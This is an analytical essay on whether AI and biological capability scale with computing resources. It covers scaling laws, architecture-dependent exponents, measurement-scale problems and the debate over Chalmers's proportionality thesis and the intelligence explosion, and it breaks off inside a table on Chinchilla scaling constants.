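# Is intelligence proportional to computing resources? Capability, cost and sub-optimal architectures

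## Capability, resources and architecture

Biologists face the question of whether intelligence is proportional to computing resources when they compare the brains of different species, and engineers face it when they decide how much computation to use for a new AI system. Two systems with equal resources can differ widely in what they can do, because the arrangement of their parts matters as well as the number. An answer therefore needs three terms: capability, resources and architecture.

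Capability is how well a system performs over a stated range of tasks, on a stated measure. The range matters because a pocket calculator outperforms any person at long division but can do almost nothing else. The widest range that theorists have formalised includes every task a computer could in principle simulate. The Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's average performance across these tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score in *From AGI to ASI* to give some formal grounding to the idea of a continuum of machine intelligence, but do not try to calculate it for a real system. Practical measures are narrower, and include the share of questions a system answers correctly, the number of facts it stores and, for language models, the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

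Some critics object that intelligence is not a single quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they point out that humans are still plainly ahead of chimpanzees. That reply establishes an ordering, but proportionality also requires a measure with a fixed zero. Without one, it makes no sense to say that one mind has four times the capability of another, and even with one, the ratio can depend on which measure is chosen.

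Resources are what a system uses to perform or learn. Some, such as memory, remain as the system runs. In a brain, these include neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and synapses, the connections between them. In an artificial neural network, they include parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Others, such as energy, time and operations (the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs), are used up. Data, or experience, is what the system learns from.

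A system uses some resources to learn and others to act. For AI, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes training-time scaling, which enlarges the model or its data before anyone uses it, from test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on a particular query through longer deliberation, several attempts or a search over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines both in one compute budget. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens (word fragments) takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k attempted answers adds 2Nk, so each additional parameter increases the computation needed for every answer. By this accounting, a developer who plans to draw many answers does better with a smaller model trained on more text than would be best if only training computation counted.

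Different capabilities also depend on different resources. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so it has far more total parameters than active ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in knowledge and active parameters for only 41 per cent, so total parameters mattered more for remembering facts than computation per token did.

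Architecture is how the resources are organised: the wiring, the learning rule and the division into parts. In the cerebral cortex, most synapses join neurons that lie close together, a minority of long fibres link distant regions, and synapses strengthen or weaken with the activity of the neurons they connect. A brain with the same number of neurons but different wiring would have a different architecture. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer, the design behind most present-day language models, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Engineers can build both with the same number of parameters, train them on the same text and get different results.

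In symbols, C = f(R, A), where C is capability, R resources and A architecture.

### The shape of the curve

Suppose the architecture stays fixed while one resource grows. The table compares five possible relations between capability and that resource. In each case, the system starts with a capability of 10 at 100 units of the resource, which then quadruples twice.

| Form | Example | C at R = 100 | C at R = 400 | C at R = 1,600 | Elasticity |
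|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, C = kR | C = R/10 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 1 throughout |
| Linear with intercept, C = kR + b | C = R/20 + 5 | 10 | 25 | 85 | 0.5 at first, rising towards 1 |
| Power law, C = kR^a | C = R^0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 throughout |
| Logarithmic, C = k log R + b | C = 5 log₁₀ R | 10 | 13 | 16 | 0.22 at first, falling towards 0 |
| Threshold | C = 10 below R = 300, 50 from there on | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 except at the step |

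Elasticity, in the last column, is the percentage change in capability for a one per cent change in resources. In calculus it is (dC/dR) × (R/C), the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. Only a power law has the same elasticity everywhere, equal to its exponent a. The proportional relation is a power law with a = 1, and an exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. Quadrupling the resources multiplies capability by about 1.5 if a = 0.3 and by 8 if a = 1.5.

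The amount of factual information a language model can store is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on biographies of imaginary people and calculated the smallest number of bits each model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their width or depth, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. The constant depends on the method, but in both experiments a model with four times the parameters stored roughly four times as much.

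Stored knowledge grows in proportion to parameters but only as the square root of training operations. Storing four times as many facts takes four times as many parameters and, if each fact is seen 1,000 times, four times as much training text. Training operations are about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (the 6ND rule), so they rise sixteenfold.

An intercept matters most in small systems. In the memorisation experiments of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the best-fitting straight line was 0.785 bits per parameter plus a fixed 625 bits. Those 625 bits were about 13 per cent of what the smallest model stored, so on this line a model four times larger would store about 3.6 times as much. In a model a thousand times larger, the intercept would be a negligible share of the total. An intercept can also be negative. If an animal had to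 devote a fixed number of neurons to running its body, for example, four times the neurons would bring more than four times the capability for other tasks.

Li found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of parameter count across 93 models with openly available parameters, ranging in size from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Multiplying the parameter count by a fixed factor added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. The results also suggest how a smooth curve can arise from thresholds. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. Within a tier, the score stays low, climbs around a certain model size and levels off. The climb happens at a different size for each tier, and the average across tiers is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size.

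Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the architecture and training method use them. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that it grows about tenfold a year, roughly the combined effect of better hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Five more years at that rate would multiply capability by 100,000 if capability is proportional to effective compute, but would add five equal increments if returns are logarithmic.

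### Constant factors and exponents

A change of architecture can shift such a curve or change its slope. In a shift, design B might always need three times the resources of design A to reach the same capability. A is more efficient, but B can match it at any scale with three times the hardware. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a modest gap of this sort. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, two newer Transformer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, stored 1.3 times less per parameter than the older GPT-2 design, so they would have needed about 1.3 times as many parameters to match it. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the gap nearly disappeared.

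A lower exponent is a more serious handicap, because the multiple of resources needed to compensate for it grows with scale. Let A follow C = R^0.4 and B follow C = R^0.3, so that both have a capability of 1 at R = 1. B matches A when its resources equal A's raised to the power 4/3. At a thousand units A reaches a capability of about 16, and B needs ten thousand units, 10 times as many, to do the same. At a million units A reaches about 251, and B needs a hundred million, 100 times as many. If both designs receive equal resources, B has half of A's capability at a thousand units and a quarter at a million. Below one unit B is ahead, so a test on small systems alone could favour the design that does worse at scale.

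The gap between LSTMs and Transformers appears to be of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same web text, in sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They subtracted the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a lenient target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The ratio between the exponents is 1.39, close to the 1.33 of the invented example, and it implies that the multiple of computation the LSTM needs grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation.

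Most other improvements that they tested behaved like constant factors. A Transformer without four refinements introduced after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, barely below that of the modern version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains how constant-factor and scale-dependent improvements differ in the testing they need. If an improvement halves the computation at 10^15 operations and still halves it at 10^25, one test at one size is enough. If it instead cuts the computation a thousandfold at the larger size, only tests at many sizes can reveal its value. The idea of effective compute is also weaker for scale-dependent improvements, because no single multiplier converts operations under one design into operations under the other.

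Researchers disagree about how often architecture changes the exponent. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted statistical models to the record of past systems and judged that changes in the exponent contributed negligibly to progress. Those systems differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach's group varied the design under controlled conditions. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that general features of current language models fix the exponents, and that details of architecture and data change only the coefficients. On their account, the removable loss is the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count and the other to the cube root of the amount of training data. If a developer divides computation optimally between parameters and data, the removable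 loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation.

Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs further testing. It fits the near-equality of the older and newer Transformers, and it need not extend to LSTMs, because part of the argument depends on how Transformer layers average out one another's errors. It agrees less well with the measured exponent, which was 0.093 rather than the 0.167 of a sixth root. However, the formula is meant for large, well-trained models, and those in the experiment were small.

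Their small size also limits what the experiment can establish about present systems. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that all the improvements they counted gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Varying the assumed gap between the exponents by 25 per cent produced estimates from 485 to 35,860 times. They also acknowledge that a more thorough search for LSTM training settings might narrow the gap. The evidence that the handicap grows within the range they tested is considerably stronger than any estimate of its size at the frontier.

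There is less evidence on architectures closer to the brain. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studies artificial networks whose units each do substantial processing, as biological neurons do. Weakening the units lowered one exponent in the fitted scaling model, and making the connections sparser raised another. Architecture therefore seems able to affect more than a constant factor in these networks too.

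The equation C = f(R, A) leaves three separate questions open. The first is how capability changes with resources for a given architecture. The second is how a change of architecture affects that curve, whether by shifting it or by altering its slope. The third is whether the designs that evolution and engineers have produced are the best available for their resources. Theorists define this standard precisely for a program on a given machine and call it bounded optimality. Transformers could have sharply diminishing returns while some undiscovered design did far better. A design could also fall well short of the best and still reach a given level of capability, if the extra resources it needs are available.

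## Which quantity is proportional to which, and on what scale

Debates about the future of AI often conflate two claims about proportionality. The first is that capability is proportional to resources, so a computer with ten times the processing power would be ten times as capable. The second is that design ability is proportional to capability, so a mind 10 per cent more capable than another could build machines 10 per cent more capable than the other's. Either could be true without the other. If returns to hardware were logarithmic, able designers might still make steady progress by improving software. If capability rose in exact proportion to hardware, a very capable machine might still be a poor designer of machines. Yudkowsky and Soares allow in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that more hardware will not always make an AI smarter and, as a separate matter, that greater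 intelligence will not always bring greater power.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the claim about design ability a proportionality thesis. It is the crucial assumption in his version of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Such a machine could therefore design one better than itself, and the next machine could do the same.

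Chalmers divides the argument into three premises. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that superintelligence will follow soon after that, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities.

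The proportionality thesis supports the step to superintelligence. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between AI₁ and its creator, AI₀. If greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃, and so on. To ensure that these steps add up to a large increase, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

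None of this depends on how much intelligence increases with more hardware. Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, and in 2010 he thought software was the main bottleneck in AI.

He also gives a version that replaces "intelligence" with any capacity G, such as programming ability. G(x) is the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) is the largest amount in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more G than they have and if, among those systems' descendants, one with m times as much G as another always has at least m times as much G′ (that is, the elasticity of G′ with respect to G is at least 1). An explosion in G would matter to people only to the extent that G correlates with capacities they care about, such as the capacity to do science.

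Chalmers names several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these.

A simple model illustrates how demanding the thesis is. Suppose human ability is 1 and a designer of ability G can build a system of ability 1.1 × G^a. If a = 1, every generation is 10 per cent more able than the last, without limit. If a = 0.5, the successive gains are 10, 4.9 and 2.4 per cent, very close to Chalmers's example, and ability never exceeds 1.21. Even with a = 0.9, the ceiling is only about 2.6. The model includes only the designer's ability, but in practice faster hardware or more designers could raise the ceiling. Chalmers similarly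 argues that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce some of the effects of an explosion. He also needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

His evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by well over 10 per cent. His example is Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. He suggests that Turing had a relatively small advantage in design capacity over an average human, but that Turing could design a computer while the average human designs nothing important.

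Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example covers only one point on the growth curve, very early in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or run into shortages and bottlenecks. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at that point and still deny that it will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems.

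The locality objection seems methodologically sound, because the elasticity at one point on a curve does not constrain the elasticity further along. Chalmers considers only a finite number of generations, which leaves him less of the curve to defend, but a single point is still not enough evidence for that part. He can partly answer the charge of equivocation, because the version with G lets him speak of design capacity throughout. Thorstad anticipates this reply. It is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design capacity, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's achievements may be evidence that it was very large.

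The example also fails to yield a ratio, because comparing a computer with nothing of importance means comparing a quantity with zero. The history would look the same if designing a computer required a threshold of ability that Turing had passed and most people had not. Such a threshold is compatible with almost any elasticity above it.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them. He also described a parallel suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teachers also teach teachers, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a teaching explosion ought to follow. Chalmers doubts that a proportionality thesis applies there.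 A teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and returns may diminish because pupils' brains are limited. Anyone who expects an explosion in AI therefore has to explain how designing machines differs from teaching. One possible difference is that a designer can change the machine's architecture, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

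### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Both claims about proportionality make sense only if ratios between levels of capability are meaningful. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose that a human scores 100 on some measure and that each generation of machines scores 10 per cent more than the last. If we replace this measure with its base-10 logarithm, the human scores 2 and each generation adds about 0.041. That is a gain of 2.1 per cent from a score of 2, but only 1.0 per cent from a score of 4, which corresponds to 10,000 on the original measure. The same machines therefore show constant returns on the original measure and diminishing returns on the logarithmic one.

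Chalmers considers only measures that match intuition well enough for "far greater than human intelligence" to keep its ordinary meaning in the conclusion. This helps less than it might, because most people have much firmer intuitions about how to rank intelligence than about how to measure amounts of it. Few would hesitate to rank a chimpanzee above a mouse, but there is no intuitive answer to how many times more intelligent the chimpanzee is.

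In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. Three of his types are relevant here.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
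| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, or a count of objects |

The ratio of two temperatures depends on whether they are measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers 20 and 10 in Celsius have a ratio of 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The ratio of two lengths doesn't depend on the unit, so a table twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

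Elasticity makes sense only on a ratio scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's principle as using only those statistics that stay the same under every legitimate change of numbers. Multiplying all capability scores by a constant leaves elasticity unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If C = R/10, the elasticity is 1 everywhere, but adding 10 points to every score lowers it to 0.5 at R = 100. The same problem affects statements about growth. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually refer to relative growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, and more rarely to absolute growth, on which it equals a rise from 2 to 3. An interval scale supports comparisons of absolute growth only.

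Narens (1981) points out that assuming a particular type of scale for a variable means making empirical assumptions about that variable. Stevens held that a ratio scale requires a procedure for establishing that two ratios are equal. He thought such scales were rare in psychology but possible, and gave as an example the sone scale of loudness, which rests on listeners' judgements of the ratios between tones. Psychologists have no accepted procedure of this kind for intelligence.

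The ratio between two IQ scores depends on the conventions used to set the scale. Test makers rank people by their raw scores and convert the ranks into numbers that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 84 per cent of people receives 115, and someone who does better than about 98 per cent receives 130. If test makers chose an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead, an IQ of 70 would become 300 and an IQ of 140 would become 767. People's ranks would stay the same, but the ratio between the two scores would rise from 2 to about 2.6.

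Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. Riot IQ, a company that offers an IQ test, goes further and says that IQ is an interval scale, so the difference between 80 and 90 equals the difference between 110 and 120. But it denies that a score of 140 represents double the intelligence of a score of 70.

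### A worked example from chess

Chess ratings have a more exact meaning than IQ, because they predict results. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's expected share of the points against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings, D:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A draw counts as half a point for each player. The odds are a player's expected share of the points divided by the opponent's, and they equal 10^(D/400), where D is the player's rating lead. A rating lead of 400 therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. The lead is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Elo ratings form an interval scale, since adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

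Suppose, for illustration, that a chess engine gains 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles, though a real engine's gain need not stay constant. Having h times the original hardware amounts to log₂ h doublings, so the engine gains 60 × log₂ h points. Its odds against the original version are then 10^(60 × log₂ h / 400), or about h^0.5.

| Hardware | Elo gain | Odds against the original engine | Expected share of points |
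|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 × | 120 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 16 × | 240 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 64 × | 360 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 256 × | 480 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 1,024 × | 600 | 31.6 | 97% |

The same games produce three differently shaped curves. As hardware increases, the Elo rating rises logarithmically, the odds rise with the square root of the hardware, and the share of points flattens out as it approaches 100 per cent. The exponent for the odds depends on how many Elo points the engine gains from each doubling of hardware. Doubling the odds takes 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120.4 points, so a gain of g points per doubling of hardware gives an exponent of g/120.4. An engine that gained 120 points per doubling would have odds almost exactly proportional to its hardware, although its Elo rating would still rise logarithmically.

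Odds and the square of the odds both have a ratio scale, because choosing a different reference opponent only multiplies everyone's value by a constant. They also rank players in the same order. Odds may seem more natural because they describe results directly, but for the engine that gains 60 points per doubling, the square of the odds is almost exactly proportional to hardware.

If an architecture's capability keeps rising with computing resources, we can choose a scale on which the two are proportional. Where C = f(R), this scale measures each level of capability C by the amount of resource R that the architecture needs to reach it, so capability is proportional to resources by definition. The claim that intelligence is, or is not, proportional to computing resources therefore has no content until someone gives an independent reason for the scale.

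### Measures with a claim to be more than conventions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, objected that any measure of intelligence that people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that machines could overtake people on the measure, but it does not support claims about ratios, because caring about a quantity does not determine its unit or zero point.

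The Legg-Hutter score is the most ambitious attempt to do without a human standard. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted to formalise machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, limited to at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much, and one with 20 more bits for about a millionth.

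This score is zero for an agent that earns no reward anywhere, but its ratios are still hard to interpret. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so changing the language alters the weights and therefore the ratio between two agents' scores. The score also has a maximum, so no agent's score can stay proportional to its resources indefinitely. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an order relation in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proved optimal in a certain sense. The longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), examines whether the measure puts simple learning algorithms in a sensible order. The measure's rankings are therefore better supported than its ratios. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explains that the score is only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach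 it but never finish, and that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in 2019. As Thorstad summarises it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it had built in, how much experience it received and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. On this definition, a program that plays well after ten games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million games to play equally well. Efficiency relates output to input, so intelligence in this sense is closer to a property of the architecture than to capability. More training data may raise a system's skill at chess without making it acquire skills more efficiently. Someone using Chollet's definition can therefore agree that capability grows with data but deny that intelligence does.

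Economic value has a true zero, and at fixed prices twice as much money buys twice as much. But a system's earnings depend on the market as well as on the system. If only one firm has a program that translates as well as a professional, the firm can charge nearly a professional's fee. Once fifty firms have such a program, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, although the program is as good as before. A small lead in quality can also bring in most of the revenue if every customer chooses the best product.

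Another candidate is task length, the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a system can usually complete, on which there is a growing body of data. Time has a ratio scale, but a system that can do two-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as capable as one limited to one-hour tasks. If a system makes fatal errors at random, at a constant rate, and gets through an hour's work without one 90 per cent of the time, it will complete half of its tasks when they are about 6.6 hours long. If its success rate for an hour's work rises to 99 per cent, that length rises to about 69 hours. The hourly success rate has then risen by a tenth, and the task length more than tenfold. The task length may matter more to an employer who wants to hand over whole projects, and the hourly success rate to one who checks the work every hour, but neither measure shows how much more intelligent the system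 has become.

### Comparisons that survive any rescaling

Some comparisons do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If design A outperforms design B with equal resources, it does so on every scale that preserves the order of the results. A different set of tasks, however, may reverse the ranking.

The amount of a resource that one design needs to match another is equally secure, because an experimenter only has to recognise when two systems perform equally well. Gundlach and colleagues would have found that the LSTM needed the same multiples of computation to match the Transformer if they had squared their measure of error or taken its logarithm. These multiples are ratios of computation, which has a true zero, as do neurons, parameters and energy.

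Using a different scale to measure capability changes each design's exponent, but it also does not affect how such a handicap grows, as long as both designs are measured on the same scale. In the earlier example, squaring the measure of capability changes the exponents from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.6, but the weaker design still needs the same resources to match the stronger one.

Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure capability. An engineer might report that a chess engine needed 10 times the hardware to go from club level to master and 100 times to go from master to world champion. These multiples are the same on any scale of chess skill. But to call them diminishing returns, the engineer has to assume that the two steps are of comparable size.

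Whether a series of ever-better designers has a ceiling depends only on the order of ability levels. The series has a ceiling if some possible level of ability is above that of every machine in it. In the model above, designers with a = 0.5 never reach 1.3 times human ability, and renumbering the levels would not change that.

Changing the scale for capability can also make one relation proportional while altering the shape of the other. Suppose that capability rises as the square root of computation, and that design ability, measured as the factor by which a designer's improvements cut the computation needed for a fixed task, rises as capability to the power 1.5. Design ability then rises as computation to the power 0.75. If an analyst squares the measure of capability, capability becomes proportional to computation. Design ability still has the same relation to computation, but it now rises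 only as capability to the power 0.75. Anyone who argues that capability is proportional to resources, and design ability to capability, must therefore use the same measure of capability for both claims.

Both claims can be replaced by questions that don't depend on the measure. For resources and capability, the question is how many times more neurons, operations or energy one design needs than another to do the same work, and whether that multiple grows as the work gets harder. For design ability, it is whether each generation of designers can reduce the resources needed for the same work by at least as large a factor as the generation before.

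## The case for diminishing returns in computers

The most advanced chips held about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad argues that intelligence did not grow nearly as much, and he uses this as evidence against the idea that self-improving machines will soon far surpass humans.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows sublinearly with computing resources, so exponential growth in intelligence would need resources to grow faster than exponentially. Processing speed, memory and search depth have grown exponentially for decades, that is, by a roughly constant percentage a year. If intelligence were proportional to these quantities, it would also grow exponentially for as long as the hardware trends lasted. Thorstad gives two reasons to think it is not proportional. First, computers would then have become 33 million times more intelligent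 in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. Second, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

The transistor argument is the weaker of the two because it relies on people's weak intuitions about ratios of intelligence. On some narrow measures, computers have improved that much, since a 2022 chip performs many millions of times as many additions per second as a 1972 chip. Thorstad more reasonably demands that his opponents say in what sense intelligence has increased so much, and then explain why more intelligence in that sense would make computers better at designing machines. Additions per second have increased enough, but that doesn't explain why computers would design better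 machines.

The last step also has a gap, because "sublinear" covers both logarithmic returns and power laws with an exponent below 1, and the conclusion follows only if returns are logarithmic. Suppose capability is the base-10 logarithm of resources. Doubling capability from 3 to 6 and again to 12 then requires resources to grow from a thousand to a million to a trillion, which is faster than exponential growth. If capability is instead the square root of resources, it doubles each time resources quadruple. Exponential growth in hardware then produces exponential growth in capability, at half the rate. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on returns being close to logarithmic, and the evidence for that comes from Thompson's group.

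### Computing power in five applications

Thompson and colleagues collected records of how well programs performed and how much computing power they used, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Application | Measure | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
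|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Average temperature error | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 73–94% across forecasts |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Wells that strike oil | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 world computer championship, a period in which the computing power that programs used rose about a hundred-million-fold. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, planned their hardware on the assumption that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. The slope in the data is close to that figure.

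Chess programs get logarithmic returns from computing power because the number of positions they must evaluate multiplies with every turn they look ahead. With 10 options at each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six turns means a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computation. Weather models have a similar but milder problem. They divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length of a block in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

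Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The protein-folding slope comes from five data points, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the group checked reported how much computing they used. The oil result comes only from BP. The group had planned to study four companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its success rate jumped between 0 and 100 per cent from year to year. The BP figure also depends on a large adjustment for the exhaustion of easy sites, which lowered the success rate at a given level of computing by about 14 percentage points a year. Without that adjustment, the slope would imply that the roughly 200,000-fold rise in BP's computing power between 1999 and 2020 increased its success rate by more than 200 percentage points.

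In all five cases, programs improved over the same decades as hardware, so a line fitted to hardware alone will include some of the effect of better programs. Thompson's group defend their causal reading by citing engineers' own experiments, such as tests in which weather forecasters let a calculation run for longer. These tests show that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for the whole slope. The group also cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's hardware. If better programs account for part of the improvement, the returns to hardware alone are smaller than the table suggests.

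Edward Felten, a computer scientist, made a similar argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He showed that computer chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although hardware and algorithms had each improved exponentially. He then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, it would have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion. Felten finds this plausible but does not claim to know it. The chess record is not enough to decide whether he is right, because it shows how playing strength depends on hardware, not how design ability depends on intelligence.

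The logarithmic result in chess depends on measuring skill by Elo rating, which Felten calls the natural measure. As the previous section showed, a rating lead is the logarithm of the odds against an opponent. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds follow a power law in computing power with an exponent of 0.6. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so in one of Thorstad's own examples the odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 24 per cent a year. The odds still grow sublinearly with computing power, but not in the way Thorstad's conclusion requires.

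Weather forecasting supports his case better, because forecast error is measured in degrees, has a true zero and does not depend on a rating system. The error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. On the fitted line, that improvement, which does not quite halve the error, takes more than a hundred million times the computing power. Part of the reason is that small differences in today's atmospheric conditions grow into large differences later. A poor return on computing can therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as much as any weakness in the machine.

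### Neural scaling laws

The records of chess and weather mix many designs. Neural scaling laws come from experiments that keep the design nearly fixed while varying its size and training data. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a network's loss from its resources. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

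L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants they published were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann's group tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both numbers by the square root of ten, about 3.16, raises the training computation tenfold. The table gives the predicted loss before and after this increase, using both the published constants and a later correction.

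| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.083 → 0.056 | 0.081 → 0.055 |
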